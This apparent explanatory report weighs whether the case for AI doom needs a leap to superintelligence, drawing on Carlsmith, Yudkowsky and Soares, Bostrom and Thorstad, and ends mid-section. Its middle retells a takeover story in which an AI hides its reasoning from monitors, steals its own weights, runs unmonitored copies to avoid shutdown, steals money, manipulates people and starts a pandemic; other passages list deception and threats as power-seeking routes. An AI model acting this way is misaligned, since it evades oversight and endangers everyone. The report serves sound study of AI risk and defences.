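# Does the case for AI doom depend on a superintelligence with sweeping power over the physical world?

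## What the argument claims and what it assumes

The case for AI doom is the argument that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity with no say in its own future. Its best-known recent statement is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The book is about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Its thesis, which Kraus (2025) quotes in the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is that if any group builds such a system with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

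Critics often reply that nobody has shown such a system to be possible, or that it would lack the physical power described in the story. These objections defeat the whole case only if it depends on the claims they dispute.

### Four claims

The argument usually combines four claims. The first is that people will build very capable AI. The second is that this AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The third is that misaligned AI could defeat or displace humanity, and the fourth is that nobody could undo the result.

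A more detailed version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He sets out six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.
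2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in damaging ways (he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage as a mark).
5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
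6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Premises 1 and 2 correspond to the claim that people will build very capable AI, and premises 3 and 4 to the claim about misalignment. Premise 5 contains two claims because of the word "permanently". Someone might accept that AI systems could seize control of a country or an economy but doubt that they could keep it forever.

The first half of the argument depends far less on superintelligence than the second. Companies can build very capable AI, and training can give it the wrong goals, without any system going far beyond human ability. The dispute over a leap in capability is mostly about whether AI could defeat or displace humanity, and whether humanity could recover. This report focuses on those two questions and leaves aside the large, separate questions of how soon very capable AI will arrive and how hard it is to align.

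The ability an AI would need to defeat humanity also depends on humanity's defences. Kraus complains that the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book sets a very advanced AI against a world that has hardly changed, with no real regulation and no suspicion that an AI might be behind a plague. Carlsmith likewise expects a world with power-seeking AI to have better defences than the world of 2021, some of them built with AI. The ability needed may therefore rise as AI improves.

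### What "power over the physical world" could mean

The main proponents assume that a superintelligence's technology would stay within the laws of physics, although sweeping power over physical reality would, taken literally, include breaking them. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list the complaint that even a superintelligence cannot break physical law among the objections the book addresses. In another part, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they write that it does not matter how close a superintelligence could push its technology to the limits of physical possibility.

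The blogger Expertium, who takes superintelligence seriously, concedes the point about physics but argues that it settles little. Expertium says that people are quick to call things magic, and that some humans already do things that look like it. One man, for example, can identify a country from a photograph after a tenth of a second.

"Sweeping power over the physical world" can also mean inventing radically new technology quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares do claim this, and their illustration ends with microscopic factories that copy themselves. Physics alone will not settle the disagreement here, because much of it is about how many experiments such an invention would take and how fast anyone could run them. Kraus accepts that simulation and better laboratory tools could bring very large speed-ups, but he doubts that inventions of this kind would come easily, especially to a system only moderately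 beyond human ability.

An AI could also gain power through machines and people that already exist. Carlsmith lists eleven factors and mechanisms that could matter when an AI system seeks power, and developing new technology is only one of them. Others include hacking, acquiring computing power, making or stealing money, taking control of automated factories, vehicles, power grids or weapons, and getting humans to do the work by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. Expertium mentions Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. His case shows how much a confined person can do through other people, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because Guzmán had an organisation, a reputation and a fortune before he went in.

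Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", because defenders also improve and a large laboratory or factory is hard to hide. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a schematic formula in which an AI system's effective power depends on its cognitive ability, its autonomy, its resources, the authority people have delegated to it, and its coordination with other systems, given the institutions and controls around it. They attach no numbers and do not claim that more of any one factor always means more risk. Intelligence is only one input in the formula, and people can hand over authority and resources to a system that is no cleverer than they are.

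An objection to one kind of power therefore may not apply to another. If molecular factories turn out to be impossible, that would undermine a scenario that relies on them, but it wouldn't affect whether AI systems could take over a payment network.

### Two leaps that usually travel together

What critics call "the leap" has two parts. The cognitive leap is from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The technological leap is from today's technology to inventions so decisive that nobody else can counter them. Each counts as a leap only if it happens too fast for others to respond. The usual explanation for the cognitive leap is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capability grows faster and faster. Together, the two leaps are supposed to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world.

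Yudkowsky and Soares expect both, but it is quite possible to assume one and reject the other.

A leap in intelligence may not by itself change the physical world much. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that something we could call artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, has already arrived, yet the world remains much the same. This is an observation about the present, and new technology could still follow after a delay. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* makes the much bolder claim that product design has always needed repeated physical trial and error, and that no amount of intelligence will ever simulate real materials well enough to replace it. If that is right, a superintelligence could outthink everyone and still have to wait for the results of its experiments. But "ever" is a strong word, and the standard argument requires only that a superintelligence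 would need fewer experiments, though the reduction may have to be large.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a different reason to separate the two. Major inventions are mostly the work of societies. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, among them. On this view, we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than the smartest person to out-invent a whole civilisation. The argument is good against a single system slightly above human level, but Grace notes that it does not rule out great progress by a set of AI systems that together are more capable than a large number of people.

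The leap in technology can also come without the leap in intelligence. Grace, setting out the case she goes on to criticise, allows that rapid destruction might come from "highly destructive ideas being available to minds only mildly beyond our own". A single discovery of that kind would be enough to cause catastrophe, and its inventor would not have to be a superintelligence.

Carlsmith distinguishes five kinds of dramatic "take-off": fast, discontinuous, concentrated in one actor, driven by an intelligence explosion, or driven by one system improving itself. He reports that some people think the risk requires a combination of these, but he disagrees, and his argument assumes none of them. It doesn't require a single dominant system either. Many misaligned systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating with one another, could leave humans with little power, just as chimpanzees have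 little power even though no single human rules the world.

Carlsmith's argument requires less than superintelligence but, in at least some domains, more than human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as a skilled person at most mental work. He drops the assumption that the leap in capability is fast, but the systems he describes still outperform the best humans at some tasks, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. He also warns that "better than human" is a long way from "arbitrarily capable", and that beating the best individuals does not mean beating the best organisations with the best tools.

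### Three endpoints

"Doom" is as vague a word as "power". An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential catastrophe into three endpoints, which is useful because an argument has to show something different for each.

| Endpoint | What it means | What an argument must show beyond severe harm |
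|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No living members of *Homo sapiens* remain | That the harm would reach every surviving group, including remote ones |
| Irreversible collapse | People may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation | That survivors could never reorganise and rebuild |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the future | That people would have no realistic way to win that influence back |

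Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. If AI systems could shut down the world's power grids for a year, that would be strong evidence for an enormous disaster but weak evidence for extinction, because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. It also would not establish irreversible collapse. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, even a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

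Humans might also be permanently disempowered without any disaster. This could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's will, or through gradual disempowerment, as people hand over one function after another. Showing that AI cannot kill everyone would not rule out either possibility. The only safe inference is the trivial one that human extinction would also end human influence.

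How bad disempowerment would be is also debatable. Carlsmith treats this as a separate premise, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise separates the claim that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of the senses in which the term is used could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks the answer depends partly on what the AI systems would do with the future, and notes that some people are optimistic about this. He does not think humans have a deep right to rule over the systems they build, but he worries about people losing control by accident, before they have understood what they are giving up.

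### Removing the leap

To test how far the case for doom depends on a leap to superintelligence, we can remove that leap from the argument and ask which endpoint is still reachable and how likely it is.

The strict version of the test assumes that AI is about as capable as skilled people and uses technology that already exists or that arrives at a pace others can match. The milder version rules out only rapid progress, so AI may slowly surpass human ability while the rest of the world adjusts. Carlsmith designed his argument to hold under the milder version. It is harder to defend under the strict version because of the abilities he assumes AI systems have, so judging whether human-level AI would be enough requires further evidence.

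Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose a route to existential catastrophe through a leap has a 10% chance of happening, a route without one has a 5% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the total risk is 14.5%. Without the leap, the risk falls to 5%, a reduction of about two thirds. Dependence in this sense is a matter of degree, and it would be wrong to say that the argument fails without superintelligence, since some of the risk remains.

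The answer also depends on whether "doom" means only extinction or includes permanent disempowerment. If the route through the leap always ended in extinction and the other route always ended in permanent disempowerment, removing the leap would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to zero and leave the risk of disempowerment unchanged. In this example, the claim that everyone will die depends entirely on the leap, while the claim that humanity could lose its future depends on it only in part. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether "doom" needs a superintelligence.

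Treating the routes as independent simplifies the arithmetic, but real routes probably aren't independent. Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to multiply the chances of avoiding their three endpoints for the same reason. Safeguards that would stop one route might also stop the other, or the safeguards might fail together. A leap may also come before slower dangers have time to develop. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a leap, and a quarter of the futures with a leap end in catastrophe, which again gives 10%. The other 60% of futures contribute 5%, so one in twelve of them ends badly. If somebody then proved that no leap could happen, the remaining risk would be one in twelve, or 8.3%, rather than 5%, because the futures that would have had a leap would now give slower dangers time to develop.

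Published estimates seldom separate the risk that depends on superintelligence from the risk that doesn't. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Because he neither assumed nor ruled out a leap to superintelligence, his estimate combines both kinds of risk and doesn't show how much would remain if superintelligence never came.

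## The standard argument: a superintelligence that invents decisive technology

The oldest version of the argument, which is also the one that relies most on a leap, comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

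Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he wasn't predicting doom. In the famous passage, he argues only for the leap in intelligence and doesn't explain how a cleverer machine would come to control anything outside a laboratory.

### From intelligence to power

Yudkowsky connected the two leaps in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He first strengthens Good's idea with a comparison from nuclear physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium, layer by layer, at a steady pace. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. When k is below 1, a burst of activity dies away, and when it is above 1, the activity grows by itself. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the neutron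 intensity doubled every two minutes.

For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700 improvements, and then the process stops. If k is 1.0006, the process does not stop on its own. A tiny difference in what researchers put in could therefore change the outcome enormously.

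The comparison makes a threshold plausible, but it provides no estimate of k for AI and no reason to think k would stay constant once the easy improvements had run out. Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of these returns as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Yudkowsky cares about the leap because he thinks a single AI without one would be much less dangerous. In the 2008 chapter, he writes that the risks are "relatively mild" if we picture a hostile AI as a human genius. He prefers to picture an AI with the technology of a civilisation centuries ahead of ours, or one as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, whose methods look like magic.

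This concession is narrower than it first appears. In the same 2008 passage, Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the leap, described two routes to what he counted as existential catastrophe that do not require it. Many AIs of roughly genius level, which he compared to a rival tribe, might win a war and wipe humans out, or they might dominate the economy and steer the future towards goals we would find worthless. He did not dwell on these routes because he doubted that AI would climb all the way to human ability and then stop.

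Yudkowsky's explanation of how thinking could give an AI power depends on speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and he argues that a brain that computes a million times faster than ours is physically possible. Such a mind would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds and about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. To argue that it would not have to keep waiting for slow human hands, Yudkowsky imagines a whole human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms.

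He calls the goal "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the world quickly and on a large scale. His main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. They would work fast, and their raw material is everywhere. An AI that had them would not need armies or blackmail, and it could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He imagines the AI getting these machines in about a week, though he calls this route "strictly something I am thinking of" and says other technology might work instead. Whether such machines are feasible is a separate question.

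Speed is also why Yudkowsky expects one winner. An AI that obtained rapid infrastructure six hours before its nearest rival could use those hours to disable the rival's research, and so end up with all the power even if the two systems were almost equally clever.

He assumes very large jumps in intelligence because he thinks they are probable, because he thinks the assumption is conservative, and because he wants to discourage people from building AI they don't understand. Only the first is a reason to expect such a jump. The other two are reasons to design safety measures that would withstand one, much as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier lorries than it will probably carry. Readers who mistake this design assumption for a forecast will think the case for a jump is stronger than it is.

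The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument further. Bostrom (2009) listed weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as separate dangers, citing Yudkowsky for the second, but he combined them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book describes six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system good enough at the first can acquire the others. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it is too strong to stop. He tells readers not to focus on the details of the scenario, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human. Yudkowsky later put much more emphasis on this point.

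### The 2022 scenario as a lower bound

In 2022 Yudkowsky compressed the argument into one paragraph of a long list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. The general claim is that a sufficiently capable system with a reasonable connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His example of how this could happen, which closely follows the one from 2008, has five steps:

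1. The system has access to the internet.
2. It works out, mostly by thinking, how to make a first crude molecular machine.
3. It orders what it needs from ordinary companies and pays or persuades somebody, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to put the parts together.
4. The crude machine builds better machines, which multiply without any help from human industry.
5. These spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

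A competent fraudster could manage most of what steps 1 and 3 require. Steps 2 and 4 require the technological leap, and the argument depends mostly on them. Step 4 also gives the AI a reason to kill people that it would otherwise lack, because an AI that needs humans to run its power stations would destroy itself by killing them. Step 5 leaves people no chance to respond.

An older objection to step 2 has weakened. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without absurdly large computers. Yudkowsky points out that people have said this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures very well. He is right that the problem was easier than it looked. But AlphaFold 2 is a specialised tool, so its success is weak evidence that a superintelligence could invent a new kind of machine.

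Yudkowsky calls the scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He offers the molecular machines as the least that a superintelligence could do. A real one would be smarter than he is and would probably find something better. Proving that the machines wouldn't work would therefore rule out one example without refuting the thesis.

This is logically correct. The thesis is that at least one winning plan exists and that a superintelligence would find it, so ruling out a single plan doesn't refute it. But the example sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the example works. If the molecular machines were shown to be impossible, the thesis could still be true, but it would lose the example's support and rest on the general argument that a great enough intelligence finds a way.

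Yudkowsky's evidence for the example is another lower bound. He cites detailed analysis of what molecular machines could physically do, and says that even the minimum would be enough. But the analysis covers finished machines, and doesn't establish how quickly anyone could build the first one from mail-order parts.

A claim that names no mechanism is hard to test, but some evidence could still count against it. Any plan for defeating humanity requires the AI to keep running while people can still switch it off, get things done in the physical world, avoid or survive a response, and eventually manage without human labour. If one of these turned out to be slow or difficult even for the most intelligent AI possible, every plan would be less likely to work.

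If ten independent plans each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This explains the appeal of Yudkowsky's remark in the 2008 chapter that "If one path is blocked, you choose another". But if there is also a 50% chance that a common bottleneck, such as years of unavoidable laboratory work, blocks every plan, the chance of success falls to about 45%, and no number of extra plans could raise it above 50%. Critics would therefore do better to look for bottlenecks than to refute scenarios one at a time.

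It would also help to know how much extra intelligence increases a system's power. The thesis would look weaker if AI systems outperformed the best research institutes for several years and inventions kept arriving at their usual pace, and stronger if there were a run of major inventions that needed hardly any experiments. Proponents could explain away the first result by saying that the systems were not yet clever enough. That might be true, but if proponents gave the same answer at every level of ability, the thesis would predict nothing that anyone could observe before the disaster.

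Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't wait to see whether the danger is real, because we may get only one try. He agrees that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. But his 2023 letter *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argues that humanity can't try again after its first serious mistake with a system able to kill everyone, "because we are all gone". This is a good reason to take precautions against a danger that might be real, but it doesn't make the danger any more probable.

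The one-try argument also assumes a fairly sharp line between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong for humans to survive. Kraus finds no clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's work to expect one. If ability rises in small steps, some AI system may well attempt a takeover and fail before any could succeed, and people would have a chance to learn from the failure. In the standard argument, the leap in ability therefore both gives the AI the means to win and prevents humans from learning from earlier failed attempts.

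### Chess and cavalry

Proponents often use chess to explain how they can predict that humans would lose to a superintelligence without predicting its moves. A modern chess program will almost certainly beat an amateur, although nobody watching can tell which move it will make on turn twenty. Anyone who could reliably predict its moves could play as well as it does. Proponents conclude that it is unreasonable to demand an exact account of how a superintelligence would win before taking the possibility seriously.

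However, we are confident about chess because programs have played huge numbers of games against people, both sides start with the same pieces, the rules list every legal move, and the game requires only thinking. A superintelligence has no record of contests with humanity, and it would start with far fewer resources. Even in chess, a program left with only its king cannot beat a beginner who still has a full set of pieces, no matter how deeply it calculates.

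In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky replies that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans started without claws, armour or money, and got their weapons by thinking. He is right that a poor starting position need not be fatal. But humans took tens of thousands of years to get from caves to skyscrapers, and the lions and wolves they defeated had no idea what was happening. An AI would have to be much quicker, against opponents who can read about the danger.

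In a comparison that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares liken humanity's fight against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern army. Better riding wouldn't make up for the gap in technology. The officers couldn't have listed all the weapons they would face, because some depend on science that nobody had in 1825. If one side really does have two centuries of extra technology, it will almost certainly win.

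The modern army, though, arrives with weapons already made, after two centuries of work by experimenters, miners and trained factory workers. An AI would at first depend on factories and laboratories that belong to its opponents. A closer comparison might be a modern engineer who arrives in 1825 with her knowledge but no tools. She would have an enormous advantage over everyone around her, but she would still need many years to produce a jet aircraft, if she ever managed it.

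Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly object that a superintelligence would be more like a large, very fast team than a single engineer. According to Kraus, they expect machines to copy themselves in minutes and, in principle, to think thousands of times faster than people. Even at a thousand times human speed, a machine waiting a week for a delivery could do about nineteen years' worth of human thinking.

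They also respond to the objection that decisive technology would take a long time to develop, in their book's chapter *We'd Lose*. Kraus reports that they expect a superintelligence working in biochemistry to use simulation and faster laboratory tools, learn everything it could from existing data, and design its products with wide margins for error. These are sensible ways to save time, but they don't show that development would take only weeks. The cavalry analogy can't show this either, because it assumes the weapons already exist.

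### The story of Sable

By 2025 the intelligence explosion had become less important to the argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, had defined their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares said that AI improving itself was plausible but "not central at all" to his thesis. He also doesn't think there has to be a particular day when superintelligence arrives. He worries about the automation of the abilities that let humans build a civilisation: making discoveries, inventing technology, and building infrastructure that makes further things possible. If an AI with alien goals had those abilities, he expects people would die as a side effect, as ants do when people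 build a skyscraper.

This makes the argument harder to defeat, because showing that an intelligence explosion is unlikely doesn't show that AI will never far surpass humans by slower means. But a gradual rise would give governments and companies more time to respond, and probably many AI systems to help them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those systems on their side, so the slower version of the argument depends more on alignment being difficult.

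Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell a story about how an AI called Sable might cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one possible example. Like any detailed story, it is unlikely to come true in full, because each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole. Yudkowsky warned readers about this in 2008. The order of events still shows what he and Soares think an AI needs at each stage.

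Sable starts out well above human ability in at least one field. Kraus notes that it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, when its training ends. In the book, this ability comes from a new technique that makes the system much cleverer when it runs on more chips. This plot choice is important because it gives one system a sudden advantage, when the story could have had several companies' systems improving side by side.

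Sable then begins to reason in a form that the people monitoring it can't follow, and it plans to escape. It steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and runs an unmonitored copy so that it can't be switched off. Without any new physical technology, it then steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power, recruits people who are attached to their AI companions to act on its behalf, and quietly sabotages rival AI projects.

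Sable then gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic of a disease that seems mild at first but later causes cancer. It avoids killing everyone because it still needs people to keep the power on and the data centres working. The pandemic makes humanity depend on Sable, as governments and companies give AI vast amounts of computing power to search for treatments and use AI systems to replace workers who are sick or dead.

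In Kraus's summary, all of this happens before Sable becomes a true superintelligence and before it invents self-replicating factories. The book's plot supports that order. Sable holds back from fully improving itself because it isn't sure that a much smarter successor would share its goals. It needs more computing power to solve this alignment problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares's story only partly describes a takeover without a superintelligence. By the time of the pandemic, Sable has a great deal of influence and can do enormous damage, and it has used no molecular machines. But it is already far better than people at some kinds of thinking, so the story is no evidence that human-level AI could do the same. Sable also still relies on human work, and people could in principle discover what it has done and cut off its power.

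The early steps are also the easiest to block. Kraus points out that developers could treat unreadable reasoning as a warning sign and protect their model weights better, and that laboratories could tighten their security. Cheaper AI systems could watch the more capable ones for signs of plotting. Any of these measures might have stopped Sable while it was still weak, but none would help much against the system it later becomes.

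Once it has solved its own alignment problem, Sable improves itself into a true superintelligence that can out-invent and outplan everyone who might resist. It then becomes independent by getting either enough automated factories and robots to run its own supply chain or molecular machines that copy themselves, whichever comes first. The molecular machines are therefore not strictly necessary even in this story. A fully automated industrial economy would serve the same purpose, though it would be slower to build and much harder to hide.

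Humans lose any chance of regaining control once Sable can maintain its own machines. Until then, it needs people, so a strike or a shutdown can hurt it. Sable goes on to cover the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and humans die either because it kills them or because its industry makes the planet too hot to live on. At the end, it launches space probes that carry its goals to the rest of the universe.

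## The sceptical case: no leap in capability, no doom

Sable wins because it goes far beyond human ability before anyone can respond. Sceptics make two claims about such a leap. The first is that doom depends on it, because without it misaligned AI would be a dangerous technology that people had time to learn to handle. The second is that the leap is unlikely, because nobody has given a good reason to expect it.

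The most detailed argument against the leap comes from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the idea that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten) more intelligent than the average human.

### How much growth a leap would need

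If AI's intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In the model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence grows hyperbolically: it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad points out that very fast growth often slows down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A few years of rapid progress in AI are therefore poor evidence that progress will stay rapid while intelligence grows a thousandfold. He considers that hypothesis extraordinary and thinks its defenders need to provide extraordinary evidence.

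But the case for doom may need much less growth than this. Humans transformed the planet with only finite growth in their numbers, and an AI might outmatch human institutions long before it was a thousand times more intelligent than a person, if intelligence can be measured that way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. An acceleration that faded after two years would not be an explosion by this definition, but it could still be a leap in capability.

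### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, like fishing in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. In the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as at the start. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

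The history of chips also suggests a reply, since progress continued for four decades because companies kept adding researchers and money faster than the problems got harder. It takes decades to raise and train a human researcher, but a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automated research can outpace diminishing returns, because advances in one field help others and a richer economy pays for more research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The result shows that the growing difficulty of research doesn't rule out a leap, but it assumes full automation of software research, which is much of what sceptics doubt.

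Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that makes the disagreement more precise. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency

- directly changes the pace of new discoveries by *a* per cent, and
- raises AI capabilities by *b* per cent,

and that a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up discovery by *c* per cent. With all outside inputs held constant, progress keeps accelerating if

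*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

If, for illustration, *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate falls as the technology improves. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1, and growth speeds up. Thorstad's evidence is about *a*, which economists have found to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. That counts against an explosion from ordinary research, but it leaves open whether the contribution of AI, *b* × *c*, could raise the total above 1.

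### Bottlenecks, physical limits and weak returns

One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. Thorstad expects many such bottlenecks in AI research, because better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can quickly make all of these thousands of times more efficient.

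Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, already provides a small example of a bottleneck. Claude now produces so much code that human reviewers have become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But AI might remove this bottleneck by taking over code review too. Other bottlenecks may be harder to remove. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, good training data, and parts of research that still need human judgement. Two of them, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, write in a METR research note (2026) that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", which is a much weaker claim than that one is likely.

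The laws of physics also set limits. The best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them. Thorstad concludes that any way of improving AI will eventually hit such limits. This is surely true, but the limits could be far above human ability. Progress also doesn't depend only on smaller transistors. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by a factor of about 700. They add that better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power, so a shortage of electricity or money could slow progress in both algorithms and computing power.

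Thorstad's last objection is that extra hardware adds little intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

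How damaging this is depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one. Steady gains in rating therefore multiply the stronger player's advantage. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's "time horizon" is now at least a candidate. It measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and it has grown exponentially for several years. But it is based mostly on software tasks, and a system that can do a week of programming isn't necessarily forty times as intelligent as one that can do an hour.

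### What Good's successors offered as evidence

Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step in this argument by proposing that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person and suggested that a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing invented the computer and the average person invented nothing important.

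Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his example is weak evidence about the thousandth round of improvement. He also argues that the example relies on confusing intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

In Bostrom's more mathematical version, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. The growth rate is then *kI*², and intelligence reaches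 infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom based that assumption on history. He supposed that the capacity of computers had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that capacity isn't intelligence and that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows. Correcting both mistakes makes recalcitrance rise instead of fall. Bostrom also suggests faster hardware, training on the whole Library of Congress, and one brilliant insight that produces superintelligence in a single step, among other possibilities. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but far too modest, and says that the third restates the hope of an explosion.

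These criticisms show that Chalmers and Bostrom give no good argument for a leap in capability, but they don't show that the leap won't happen. Thorstad wrote before AI systems did much AI research, and there is now some direct evidence on the question.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

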